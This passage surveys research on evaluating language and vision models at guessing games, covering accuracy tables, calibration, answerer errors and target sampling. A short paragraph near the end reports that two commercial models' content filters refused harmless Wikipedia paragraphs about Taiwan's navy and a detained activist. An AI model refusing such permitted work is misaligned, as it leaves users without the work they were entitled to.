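The test used 536 descriptions from 48 conversations in which people had successfully matched pictures of dogs, baskets or tangrams. The model had to pick the target from 12, 13 or 18 candidates, depending on the set. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. GPT-5.4 answered the model's questions and, for the condition that starts with one attribute, also chose the least helpful detail in each description.

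| Accuracy (%) | Full description, no questions | Full description, optional questions | One attribute, then questions | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 67.8 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 37.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |
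| GPT-5.4-Mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 21.6 |

Seven of the eight models scored higher when they could ask questions about a full description, but none gained more than four points, and only GPT-5.4's gain was statistically significant. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 scored at least as high with one attribute and questions as with a full description and no questions, so they must have recovered most of the missing information by asking. GPT-5.4-Mini, which asked the fewest questions, scored almost 11 points lower when it started from one attribute.

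Every model did worst when limited to yes-or-no questions, and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 32 points lower than it did with one attribute. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 59.7%, which was not statistically significantly different from its score with a full description. It had an advantage over GPT-5.4, though, because it reasons before replying by default and GPT-5.4 doesn't. Gemini-3.1-Pro asked more questions than GPT-5.5 in this condition and did worse, so the number of questions doesn't explain the ranking.

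These averages obscure a surprising result for the tangrams, where GPT-5.5 found about 17 percentage points more targets with its own yes-or-no questions than with a full human description. On the set of 18 baskets, it found about 30 points fewer with its own questions. In Jones and colleagues' game, GPT-5 usually described tangrams by their shapes and positions, so GPT-5.5 may have done better when it could ask about such features. A full description isn't always easier to use than answers to one's own questions, even if it was enough for another person.

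### Is asking really the problem?

Wang and Rambow take the drop in the last column as a sign that models have trouble finding a target through their own questions. The ten-turn limit can't be the main reason for the drop. Even with 18 candidates, a model that halves the set with each question needs only a little over four questions on average, and it would have five if answers also counted as turns.

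Some of the drop may still come from the less informative answers. Giving no initial description but allowing full answers would show how much.

Mistakes in looking at the pictures could also explain part of the drop. If a model has four yes-or-no answers that are just enough to identify the target, and judges correctly 90% of the time whether the target fits each one, it will get all four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A full description usually contains spare details, so the model can misjudge one and still choose correctly. The drop could be large even for a model that asks perfect questions, unless it uses its spare turns to check. Wang and Rambow acknowledge that their conditions don't separate choosing questions from using the answers, remembering the dialogue or matching the picture.

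We also don't know how people would do with only yes-or-no answers. The human accuracy of about 97% comes from people who could talk freely, and it is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only conversations with high accuracy.

The size of the drop varies by model and by picture. Wang and Rambow repeated the test on five models with photographs of faces, using 12 expressions of the same person as candidates. Average accuracy fell from 48.7% with a full description to 30.7% with only yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy fell from 44.9% to 16.2%, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 53.7% to 52.3%.

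Some further evidence comes from a paper with the same main title, *When Seeing Is not Enough: Revealing the Limits of Active Reasoning in MLLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 models had to find one of eight pictures by asking yes-or-no questions. The best average score in this game was 0.70, whereas the large models were right more than 90% of the time when they were given a full description instead.

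Those two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the game score also depends on speed. It is

S = A × (1 + R + P) / 3

where A is accuracy, R rewards short games, and P penalises games longer than eight turns. A model that found every target but always took ten turns would score only 0.72. The formula also has an odd effect at the other end. R is 1 for a three-turn game and higher for a shorter one, so a lucky win after one turn scores 1.11, more than an informed win after three.

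### Does reasoning help a model ask?

On the tangrams, Wang and Rambow also varied how much two models reasoned before they replied:

| Accuracy on tangrams (%) | No reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no questions allowed | 50.6 | 52.4 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.4, optional questions | 52.4 | 60.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no questions allowed | 24.4 | 26.2 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, optional questions | 17.3 | 30.4 | 31.0 |

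All four rows start from a full description. Reasoning helped mainly when the models could ask questions, and medium reasoning effort gave nearly all the benefit. Wang and Rambow suggest that reasoning helps models gather and combine information through conversation.

That can't explain GPT-5.4-Mini's gain. With high effort, its average number of questions per target rounds to 0.0, yet it gained almost 14 points in the condition that allowed them. A model that asks nothing works from the same description in both conditions, so the gain must have come from another difference between them, such as the instructions or the reply format. GPT-5.4 did ask slightly more, going from 0.6 to 0.9 questions per target, so questions may account for some of its gain. This experiment didn't include the condition with only yes-or-no questions, where asking matters most.

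Liu, Wang and colleagues found that in that kind of game, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL scored 0.56 and the version trained to reason scored 0.65. The corresponding scores for Kimi-VL were 0.22 and 0.32. The versions also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning during the game.

### Do models know when they know enough?

Guessing games test whether a model can judge when another question is worth asking. Single-shot VQA doesn't test this, because the model has to answer however uncertain it is. In a guessing game, an overconfident questioner can guess too early and lose a game it could have won.

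Wang and Rambow had the models give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every choice. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the choices it rates at 70 are correct. The models reported less confidence when they had less information, but their confidence usually still exceeded their accuracy. The gap was largest in the two conditions without a full description, where accurate confidence matters most for deciding whether to keep asking questions.

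Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, doesn't add much to accuracy here because the two had a correlation of −0.96. It groups choices by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If all the models have the same confidence, the least accurate one will have the largest gap.

The models also rarely revised their earlier choices. They could do so in all three conditions with questions, but did so only 49 times, and never in the yes-or-no condition. In the other two, 26 revisions corrected a mistake, five replaced a correct choice with a wrong one, and 18 replaced one wrong choice with another. About 3,500 choices in those two conditions stayed wrong. Thirteen of Gemini-3.1-Pro's 17 revisions corrected a mistake. None of GPT-5.4's six did, although its confidence rose by 11 points on average.

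Part of the problem may be what researchers ask the model. Suppose two mugs are left and the model names one. It has a 50% chance of being right, but it can't know from the clues which mug is the target. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of measuring confidence. They asked the model whether its current guess was correct and, separately, whether the clues were sufficient to make that guess the only correct answer. They took the probability the model assigned to "true" as its confidence.

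In one study, the model guessed the answer after every turn of finished dialogues from Twenty Questions and a game about cities. On Twenty Questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right about 25% of the time. Its confidence was off by 69 points on average when it was asked whether its guess was correct, and by 41 when it was asked whether the clues were sufficient. In the cities game, the second question reduced the error from 67 points to 35, and confidence also rose more steadily as clues arrived.

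The error was still large, and repeating a question and counting how often the model gave the same answer worked better on Twenty Questions (18 points). The study tested four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

For tasks with a known set of missing facts, Huang and colleagues can check sufficiency without asking the model how sure it is. They call a finished game sufficient if the facts the model collected determine the answer, whatever answer it then gives. On the mug table, a game in which the model learned the target's colour, size and handle would be sufficient even if the model then named the wrong mug. If it learned only the colour and guessed correctly, the game would still be insufficient.

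To make a lucky first guess count for less, they also had the model play several games from the same starting information, each with a different correct answer. A model that always chose the most likely answer would fail the other games.

In the logic puzzles, models answered correctly when the researchers supplied all the missing facts. Most of their failures on incomplete puzzles therefore came from not collecting enough facts, a cause that the picture games can't isolate as clearly. With the same total number of questions, models often collected more necessary facts by asking over several turns than by asking everything at once. But in the mathematics problems, limiting models to one question per turn often led them to stop early and guess.

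### One dress among many

Wang and Mahjoubfar designed AMIGO to check whether a model has good grounds for its final guess. The model sees a gallery of numbered pictures of dresses and may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions before guessing one by its number. It loses if it reaches the limit without guessing.

The rules ban questions about obvious features, including colour, pattern, sleeve length and dress length. That leaves details such as seams, fastenings and necklines. The model also can't go through the pictures by number or try one value of a feature after another, such as a V-neck, then a square neck, then a round one. Each "skip" for breaking a rule uses up a turn.

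The researchers chose the other dresses by comparing their labelled features with the target's. At the lowest of five difficulty settings, each of these dresses shares at least 30% of the target's features, and at the highest, at least 80%. The dresses are harder to tell apart at the highest setting, but few are that similar, so the average gallery shrinks from 26 dresses to seven. This raises the chance that a random guess is right from 4.2% to 14.5%.

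### How AMIGO checks a win

After the game, a program works out which dress the answers point to:

1. It takes each valid question and its answer, along with two rewordings of the question.
2. It has the tested model answer all three versions for every dress still in the running.
3. It removes a dress only if all three replies agree with one another and contradict the answer from the game.
4. It gives every other dress a score for that question. Three matching replies earn 1 point, two out of three earn 2/3, and one out of three earns 1/3. If any reply is "unsure", the dress gets 1/2.
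5. If only one dress or none is left before the last question, it restores the previous group and uses the remaining questions only for scoring.
6. It counts the win as supported if the target has the highest total on its own. A tie isn't enough.

Suppose the answers in a game were "yes" to a tie at the waist and "yes" to a ruffled hem, and dress A is the target:

| | Tie at the waist? | Ruffled hem? | Total |
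|---|---|---|---|
| Dress A | yes, yes, yes (1) | yes, yes, no (2/3) | 1.67 |
| Dress B | yes, yes, no (2/3) | yes, unsure, yes (1/2) | 1.17 |
| Dress C | no, no, no (removed) | – | – |

If the model guessed A, the win would be supported. If all three replies about B's hem had been "yes", B would also have 1.67 points, so the win would not be supported.

Checking a game with 18 dresses and seven valid questions can take as many as 378 extra replies. To limit the cost of running the models, Wang and Mahjoubfar used 770 of the 1,000 galleries at each of the four lower settings.

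The support requirement is weaker than Huang and colleagues' test of sufficiency, because the target only has to score higher than the others. In the example, A won by half a point while B was still possible. The rules told the model not to guess until only one dress was left.

### Which wins had support?

The table shows two of the five settings, one with an average of 18 dresses and one with an average of seven. "Out of questions" is the share of games in which the model used all 20 questions without guessing.

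| (%) | Found, 18 dresses | With support | Out of questions | Found, 7 dresses | With support | Out of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 41.9 | 27.9 | 3.6 | 25.0 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 12.7 | 10.8 | 33.9 | 10.2 | 2.9 | 54.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | 7.5 | 4.9 | 52.6 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 55.3 |
| Step3-VL-10B | 7.4 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
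| Random choice | 6.1 | – | – | 14.5 | – | – |

Gemma4-31B did best with both 18 and seven dresses, well ahead of models many times its size. A third of its wins with 18 dresses had no support, as did more than half of its wins with seven.

With 18 dresses, most of Gemma4-31B's wins without support weren't random, although Wang and Mahjoubfar call such wins "random-guess correct". It won 14.0% of all games this way, compared with about 4.4% if it had guessed at random in every game that it didn't win with support. Its actual success rate in those games was similar to guessing among five dresses, so it had probably narrowed the choice to several dresses or used visual details that the check missed. With seven dresses, its success rate in games that it didn't win with support was 16.7%, close to chance, so luck is a better explanation there.

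The check's main weakness is that it relies on the tested model's own visual judgments. If the model misses the ruffles on another dress, it can wrongly eliminate that dress and make a win look supported. If it misreads the target, a win can fail the check even when the questions were good. A supported win therefore shows only that the model's guess agrees with its judgments, which may be wrong. A model that recognizes visual details more accurately could also get more supported wins from the same questions, so neither this score nor the win rate isolates questioning skill.

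### Guessing too early or never

With seven dresses, three of the five models did worse than random choice, and two of those three often failed to guess. Qwen3.5-397B found only 10.2% of the targets, but it named a dress in fewer than half of its games and was right in about 23% of those. Gemma4-12B was right in about 17% of the games in which it guessed. Both might have scored higher by guessing on the last turn, even when unsure. An ordinary VQA score can't reveal this problem, because the model always has to answer.

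In one game, Qwen3.5-397B learned that the dress had a wrap front, a V-neck, a slit, gathered fabric and a hem that was longer at the back. It then used its last nine turns to ask about combinations of these features. Each question got a "skip", and the model never guessed.

Qwen3-VL-235B had the opposite problem in the largest galleries. In the games it lost, it used only 3.6 turns on average, but even perfect questions would need nearly five answers to identify one of around 26 dresses. About half of its questions in those games broke the rules. It also often started asking before it had seen the whole gallery, which is against the rules too.

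The number of turns in a game is useful only alongside the result and the evidence the model collected. Gemma4-31B needed about six turns for its supported wins with 18 dresses, while Gemma4-12B used about 18 turns in its losses.

Wang and Mahjoubfar also tested recovery from a wrong answer. They took games that a model had won with support, reversed one yes-or-no answer, and let the model continue. Averaged over the five settings, Gemma4-31B still found the target in 59.1% of these games and Step3-VL-10B in 29.9%. The models might have lost some of the other games even if they had replayed them with the true answer, so such a replay would be a useful comparison.

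Models might do better on AMIGO if they reasoned more, but the main results don't show whether they would, because every model except Step3-VL-10B ran with its thinking mode off. The Qwen models sometimes failed to stop thinking, and Gemma was too slow. When thinking was later turned on for Gemma4-31B in the smallest galleries, its win rate fell from 25.0% to 22.4% and its supported wins fell from 9.8% to 7.5%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The study includes no closed models, so it doesn't show how GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would do.

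## How do the answerer and the choice of items change a result?

A questioner can ask sensible questions and still lose because an answer was wrong, or because the researchers happened to choose difficult targets. Either problem can make a model look worse or better than it is.

### Who gives the answers?

Researchers have used four kinds of answerer:

| Answerer | Realism | Price | Repeatability |
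|---|---|---|---|
| People (GuessWhat?! players) | high | high, since every new model needs new games | low, since people differ and get tired |
| Trained classifier (GuessWhat?!'s answering model) | low, since it can't see the target's colour | almost nothing after training | exact |
| Language model (the Entity-Deduction Arena's judge) | fair for facts, but it can't check a picture | one short reply per question | good, but not exact |
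| Multimodal model (AMIGO's answerer) | fair, but it misses some details | higher, since it has to process an image | good, but not exact |

Games with human players are slow to collect. Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2023) needed 108 volunteers and 30 days to collect about 200 games for *The Entity-Deduction Arena*, an earlier version of their Twenty Questions paper, even though a model gave all the answers. Potash (2026) had models play both roles in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, and the 408 games cost $363, about 89 cents each.

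A model answerer doesn't always give the same answer twice. Three of the six models Potash tested ignored or rejected the setting that makes replies less random, and one game went from a win to a loss when he reran it unchanged.

The answerer's instructions also affect the result. Potash first told the answerer to rely on the target's Wikipedia paragraph alone, and only 21% of its answers were "yes", when about half should have been. A paragraph about a Spanish company doesn't state that Spain is in Europe, so the answerer answered "no" to a question about Europe. Potash then told it to use ordinary knowledge as well.

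A program with a fixed table of facts avoids these problems. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the tested model is the answerer and picks a secret word from a fixed list. A program checks the model's answers against each word's categories in WordNet, a database of English words, and the model loses as soon as its answers contradict one another. But the questions can only be about categories in the table.

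### How errors build up

The Arena's judge gets about 3% of its answers wrong. If errors are independent, a full game of 20 questions has a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of containing at least one. GuessWhat?!'s original answering model makes mistakes so often that most five-question games would contain one.

Errors may not be independent, though. A judge that answers one question about a target wrongly may answer others wrongly too. The average would still be 0.6 errors per twenty answers, but the errors would fall in fewer games. In the extreme case, 3% of games would have only wrong answers and the rest would have no errors.

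Potash tested directly whether questions fail independently of one another. The questioner sees between 4 and 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs and gets exactly enough yes-or-no questions to single one out, which means ten questions for 1,024 paragraphs. For the five best models combined, the share of games won was close to 0.928ⁿ for n questions, or 47% for ten. Later questions failed no more often than earlier ones, and one failure didn't make the next more likely.

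The 7.2% of rounds that failed did so because of poor questions as well as wrong answers. Across all six models, each cause accounted for roughly half of the losses. Claude Opus 5 won only 28 of its 68 games, while the others won 45 to 56, and wrong answers caused 82% of its losses. Most of these wrong answers were "no" to a question about something in the paragraph's first sentence.

Each model played both questioner and answerer, and Claude Opus 5 came last mainly because it answered poorly. It might rank higher as a questioner if every model played with the same answerer. This would be easy to arrange, but all the scores would then depend on which answerer Potash chose.

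### When can a questioner recover?

A questioner can recover from a wrong answer only by asking more questions than it would need if every answer were correct. With the eight mugs on the table, three yes-or-no questions have eight possible patterns of answers, one for each mug. One wrong answer therefore leads the questioner to a different mug, and the questioner can't detect the mistake from the other answers.

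A questioner needs six yes/no questions to identify one of eight mugs if one answer may be wrong. With q questions, each mug can produce q + 1 patterns of answers, one with every answer correct and q with a single error. With five questions, eight mugs need 48 different patterns, but only 32 are possible. With six questions, they need 56, and 64 are possible. The questioner can ask about colour, size and handle, then ask three questions that each compare a different pair of these properties, such as "Is it either red or large, but not both?" Only one mug will then fit at least five of the six answers.

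By the same count, 20 questions can separate 1,048,576 candidates if every answer is correct. Allowing for one wrong answer lowers that to about 50,000, which is still plenty for everyday objects. Potash's questioner has no spare questions, so it usually loses the game after a wrong answer.

Repeating a question helps only if the answerer's mistakes vary. AMIGO's answerer replies to three wordings of each question, and the majority answer is used. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But a model that can't see a seam will probably miss it all three times, however the question is worded.

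Answers can also mislead without being wrong. In one of the Arena's games, where the object was a guitar, the player asked whether it needed electricity and was told "maybe", which is fair because some guitars do. The player then asked about speakers and radios before returning to musical instruments and winning. Huang and colleagues describe games in which several unclear answers about an object's material or origin led the model towards the wrong object.

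*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method for finding mistaken answers after a user rejects a guess. For each remaining candidate, a program works out which recorded answers would have to be wrong if that candidate were the target. It gives more weight to candidates that require fewer errors. The program then checks moderately suspicious answers with the user and drops very suspicious ones.

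This reduced the number of extra turns needed after a failed guess by 46% to 79%, compared with the best alternative. But the errors in these conversations came from the assistant misreading the user, and the method assumes the user's confirmation is reliable. An answerer that is wrong about the target could confirm its own mistake. Most of the guessing games here also end with the first guess, so a questioner that guesses wrong never finds out.

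### AMIGO's altered answers

In their recovery test, Wang and Mahjoubfar reversed one randomly chosen answer in games won with support. The full results, from five runs at each setting, also vary with the size of the gallery:

| Targets still found (%) | Average of five settings | 26 dresses | 7 dresses | Games available with 26 dresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 59.1 | 64.6 | 54.5 | about 194 |
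| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.5 | 49.6 | 43.0 | about 23 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 37.4 | 43.5 | 30.6 | about 57 |
| Gemma4-12B | 33.8 | 45.3 | 27.5 | about 38 |
| Step3-VL-10B | 29.9 | 18.0 | 45.3 | about 10 |

These rates aren't a fair comparison of the models, because each model continued only games it had won. Step3-VL-10B had won only about ten games with 26 dresses, so its 18.0% there is unreliable, yet it counts for a fifth of the model's average.

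Finding the target doesn't show that the model noticed the error, either, because the other answers may have been enough to identify the dress. Gemma4-31B usually needed about six of its 20 turns to win, so it had plenty left for checking. It still lost about two fifths of the altered games.

### How reliable is AMIGO's answerer?

Wang and Mahjoubfar also checked the answers. A fashion expert answered 500 of the models' questions by looking at the target dress, and agreed with AMIGO's answerer on 95.2% of them. A second model, Qwen3.5-397B, agreed with the answerer on 90.8% of 3,327 questions. Random answers would have agreed about half the time.

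Both figures are high for a single question. But if the disagreements are independent, the expert would dispute at least one answer in about 29% of games with seven valid questions, and the second model would do so in about half. There was only one expert, so we don't know how often two experts would disagree about the same seams and necklines.

The answerer runs on Qwen3-VL-235B, which is also one of the tested models and had the most influence on the labels for the dresses' features. As a questioner, it may have an advantage because it tends to interpret the dresses the same way as the answerer. It still did not beat Gemma4-31B. Using an answerer from outside the test would remove any such advantage but would require another audit.

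The program that enforces AMIGO's rules makes mistakes too. Its rulings matched people's on 94.0% of 1,000 questions. In 51 of the 60 disagreements, it allowed a question that people judged to be against the rules, so some models got information they shouldn't have had.

### Replacing the answerer

Wang and Rambow went further and repeated part of their experiment with a different Director, the player that describes the target and answers questions. They replaced GPT-5.4 with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite for one set of baskets and the tangrams. These are five of the eight models they tested:

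| Accuracy (%) | Full description, GPT Director | Full description, Gemini Director | One attribute, GPT Director | One attribute, Gemini Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 86.3 | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8 | 57.4 | 58.3 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 61.3 | 55.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.5 | 53.9 | 54.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.3 | 33.0 | 28.3 | 33.0 |

The ranking of the eight models was nearly the same with both Directors. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical, was 0.93 with a full description and 0.98 with one attribute.

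Scores can be wrong even when the ranking is stable. If a poor answerer lowered every model's score by 20 points, the rank correlation would still be exactly 1. Here the models' scores were so far apart that changes of up to 8.4 points left most of them in the same order. Models with similar scores could still swap places, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did with a full description.

Wang and Rambow didn't replace the Director in the condition that allowed only yes-or-no answers, where the model depends on the Director most. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini-3.1-Pro by three points in that condition, a lead small enough that another Director might reverse it. Both Directors are models, so they could share errors that a person wouldn't make. Models generally did better with descriptions written by GPT-5.4 than with those written by people, so results with a simulated partner may overstate how well models would do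 with a person.

### How many targets are enough?

Even with a perfect answerer, a score depends on which targets the researchers happened to choose. For a success rate p on n targets, each played once, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The earlier version of the Arena tested 30 things, and a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna trained by reinforcement learning identified 31% of them. With only 30 things, the standard error is 8.4 points, so the model's success rate on similar things could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 48%.

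Zhang and colleagues report this result as 31% ± 3. The ±3 is the variation between five runs on the same 30 targets, so it doesn't show how the score would change with 30 different ones. If the model always found some targets and never found the rest, all five runs would give the same score and the range would be ±0, however unusual the 30 targets were.

Results depended heavily on the target. Every model failed to find the same four of the 30 things. GPT-4 always missed sunglasses, which the trained Vicuna could find. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 24 points on these 30 things (49% against 25%) but by only three on the later test set of 100 (31% against 28%).

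Using more targets reduces the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many. At a success rate of 31%, a standard error of two percentage points would require about 535 targets, more than the 500 things in the later version's whole collection. Wang and Mahjoubfar tested each model on 770 galleries at most of AMIGO's settings. With 18 dresses, the 95% confidence interval for Gemma4-31B's supported wins is 24.7% to 31.2%.

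### Listed or open candidates

Twenty Questions scores from different papers are hard to compare because the questioners start with different information. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), the questioner is given the target's category, such as clothing. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, the questioner is told only that the target is a common English noun. In Cui and colleagues' games, the questioner sees every candidate.

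Giving the model a list of candidates lets researchers calculate the chance level and the value of each question, but the model then doesn't have to come up with the candidates itself. *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy* (Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT came closer to the best strategy only when it had to write out the remaining candidates at every step.

A list also lets the questioner ask about spelling. Two of Potash's six models sometimes split the paragraphs by their titles, and they were the only ones whose questions gained a full bit of information on average. Hiding the titles might not help, since a Wikipedia article usually names its subject in the first sentence. Researchers could ban such questions, but they would need a checker like AMIGO's, which would also make mistakes.

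Researchers can run each game with and without the list to find out how much it helps, as Pedrozo and colleagues did with cities. This doubles the number of games.

### Targets that reward knowledge

Famous targets test what a model knows as well as how well it asks questions. An unreleased Apple model with 65 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-3.5 on the Arena's 30 things (23% against 25%) but about half as well on its celebrities (21% against 41%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' training data differed. If so, the celebrity scores are weak evidence of which model asks better questions.

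One solution is to give the questioner the facts, as Potash does with Wikipedia paragraphs. With 1,024 paragraphs, the text is about 126,000 tokens, and the model must process it 11 times per game, or about 1.4 million tokens in total.

A content filter could also make a model lose a game that uses a long collection of real text. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, refused three of the 1,024 paragraphs, which were about Taiwan's navy, a purged Chinese intellectual and a detained Hong Kong activist. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, refused the one about the activist. Potash found the refused paragraphs by repeatedly splitting the text in half.

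### Targets seen in training

Zhang and colleagues accept that their models' training data probably included some games of Twenty Questions, but they expect the effect to be small because such games would be few and wouldn't cover every target. They didn't test this.

GuessWhat?!'s published dialogues include their targets, and AMIGO's public file gives the target for every gallery, so a model that had memorised either could win without reasoning. Having seen the pictures matters less, because a photograph doesn't reveal which object in it is the target.

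Choosing a new target for each test would prevent this, but the results would no longer be directly comparable with earlier ones. In AMIGO, it would also change the difficulty, because Wang and Mahjoubfar chose the other dresses for their similarity to the target.

That method of choosing dresses may also create a shortcut. Every dress in a gallery shares features with the target but not necessarily with the other dresses, so the most typical dress may be the target more often than chance. AMIGO's random-guess baseline wouldn't detect this, but asking each model to guess before it asks any questions would, and that takes only one extra reply per gallery.

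### Accepting the right name

The Arena requires the target's exact name, so it rejects synonyms. Zhang and colleagues considered using a model to judge whether a guess means the same thing as the target, but decided against it because the results would depend on the choice of model. The judge in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* can reply "Finished", which presumably lets it accept a synonym, but the judge can also end a game by mistake.

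A list of accepted names for each target would be more consistent, but somebody has to write it before the test and decide, for example, whether "puzzle" is close enough to "jigsaw puzzle". Games with numbered pictures avoid this problem, but only by giving the questioner a list of candidates.
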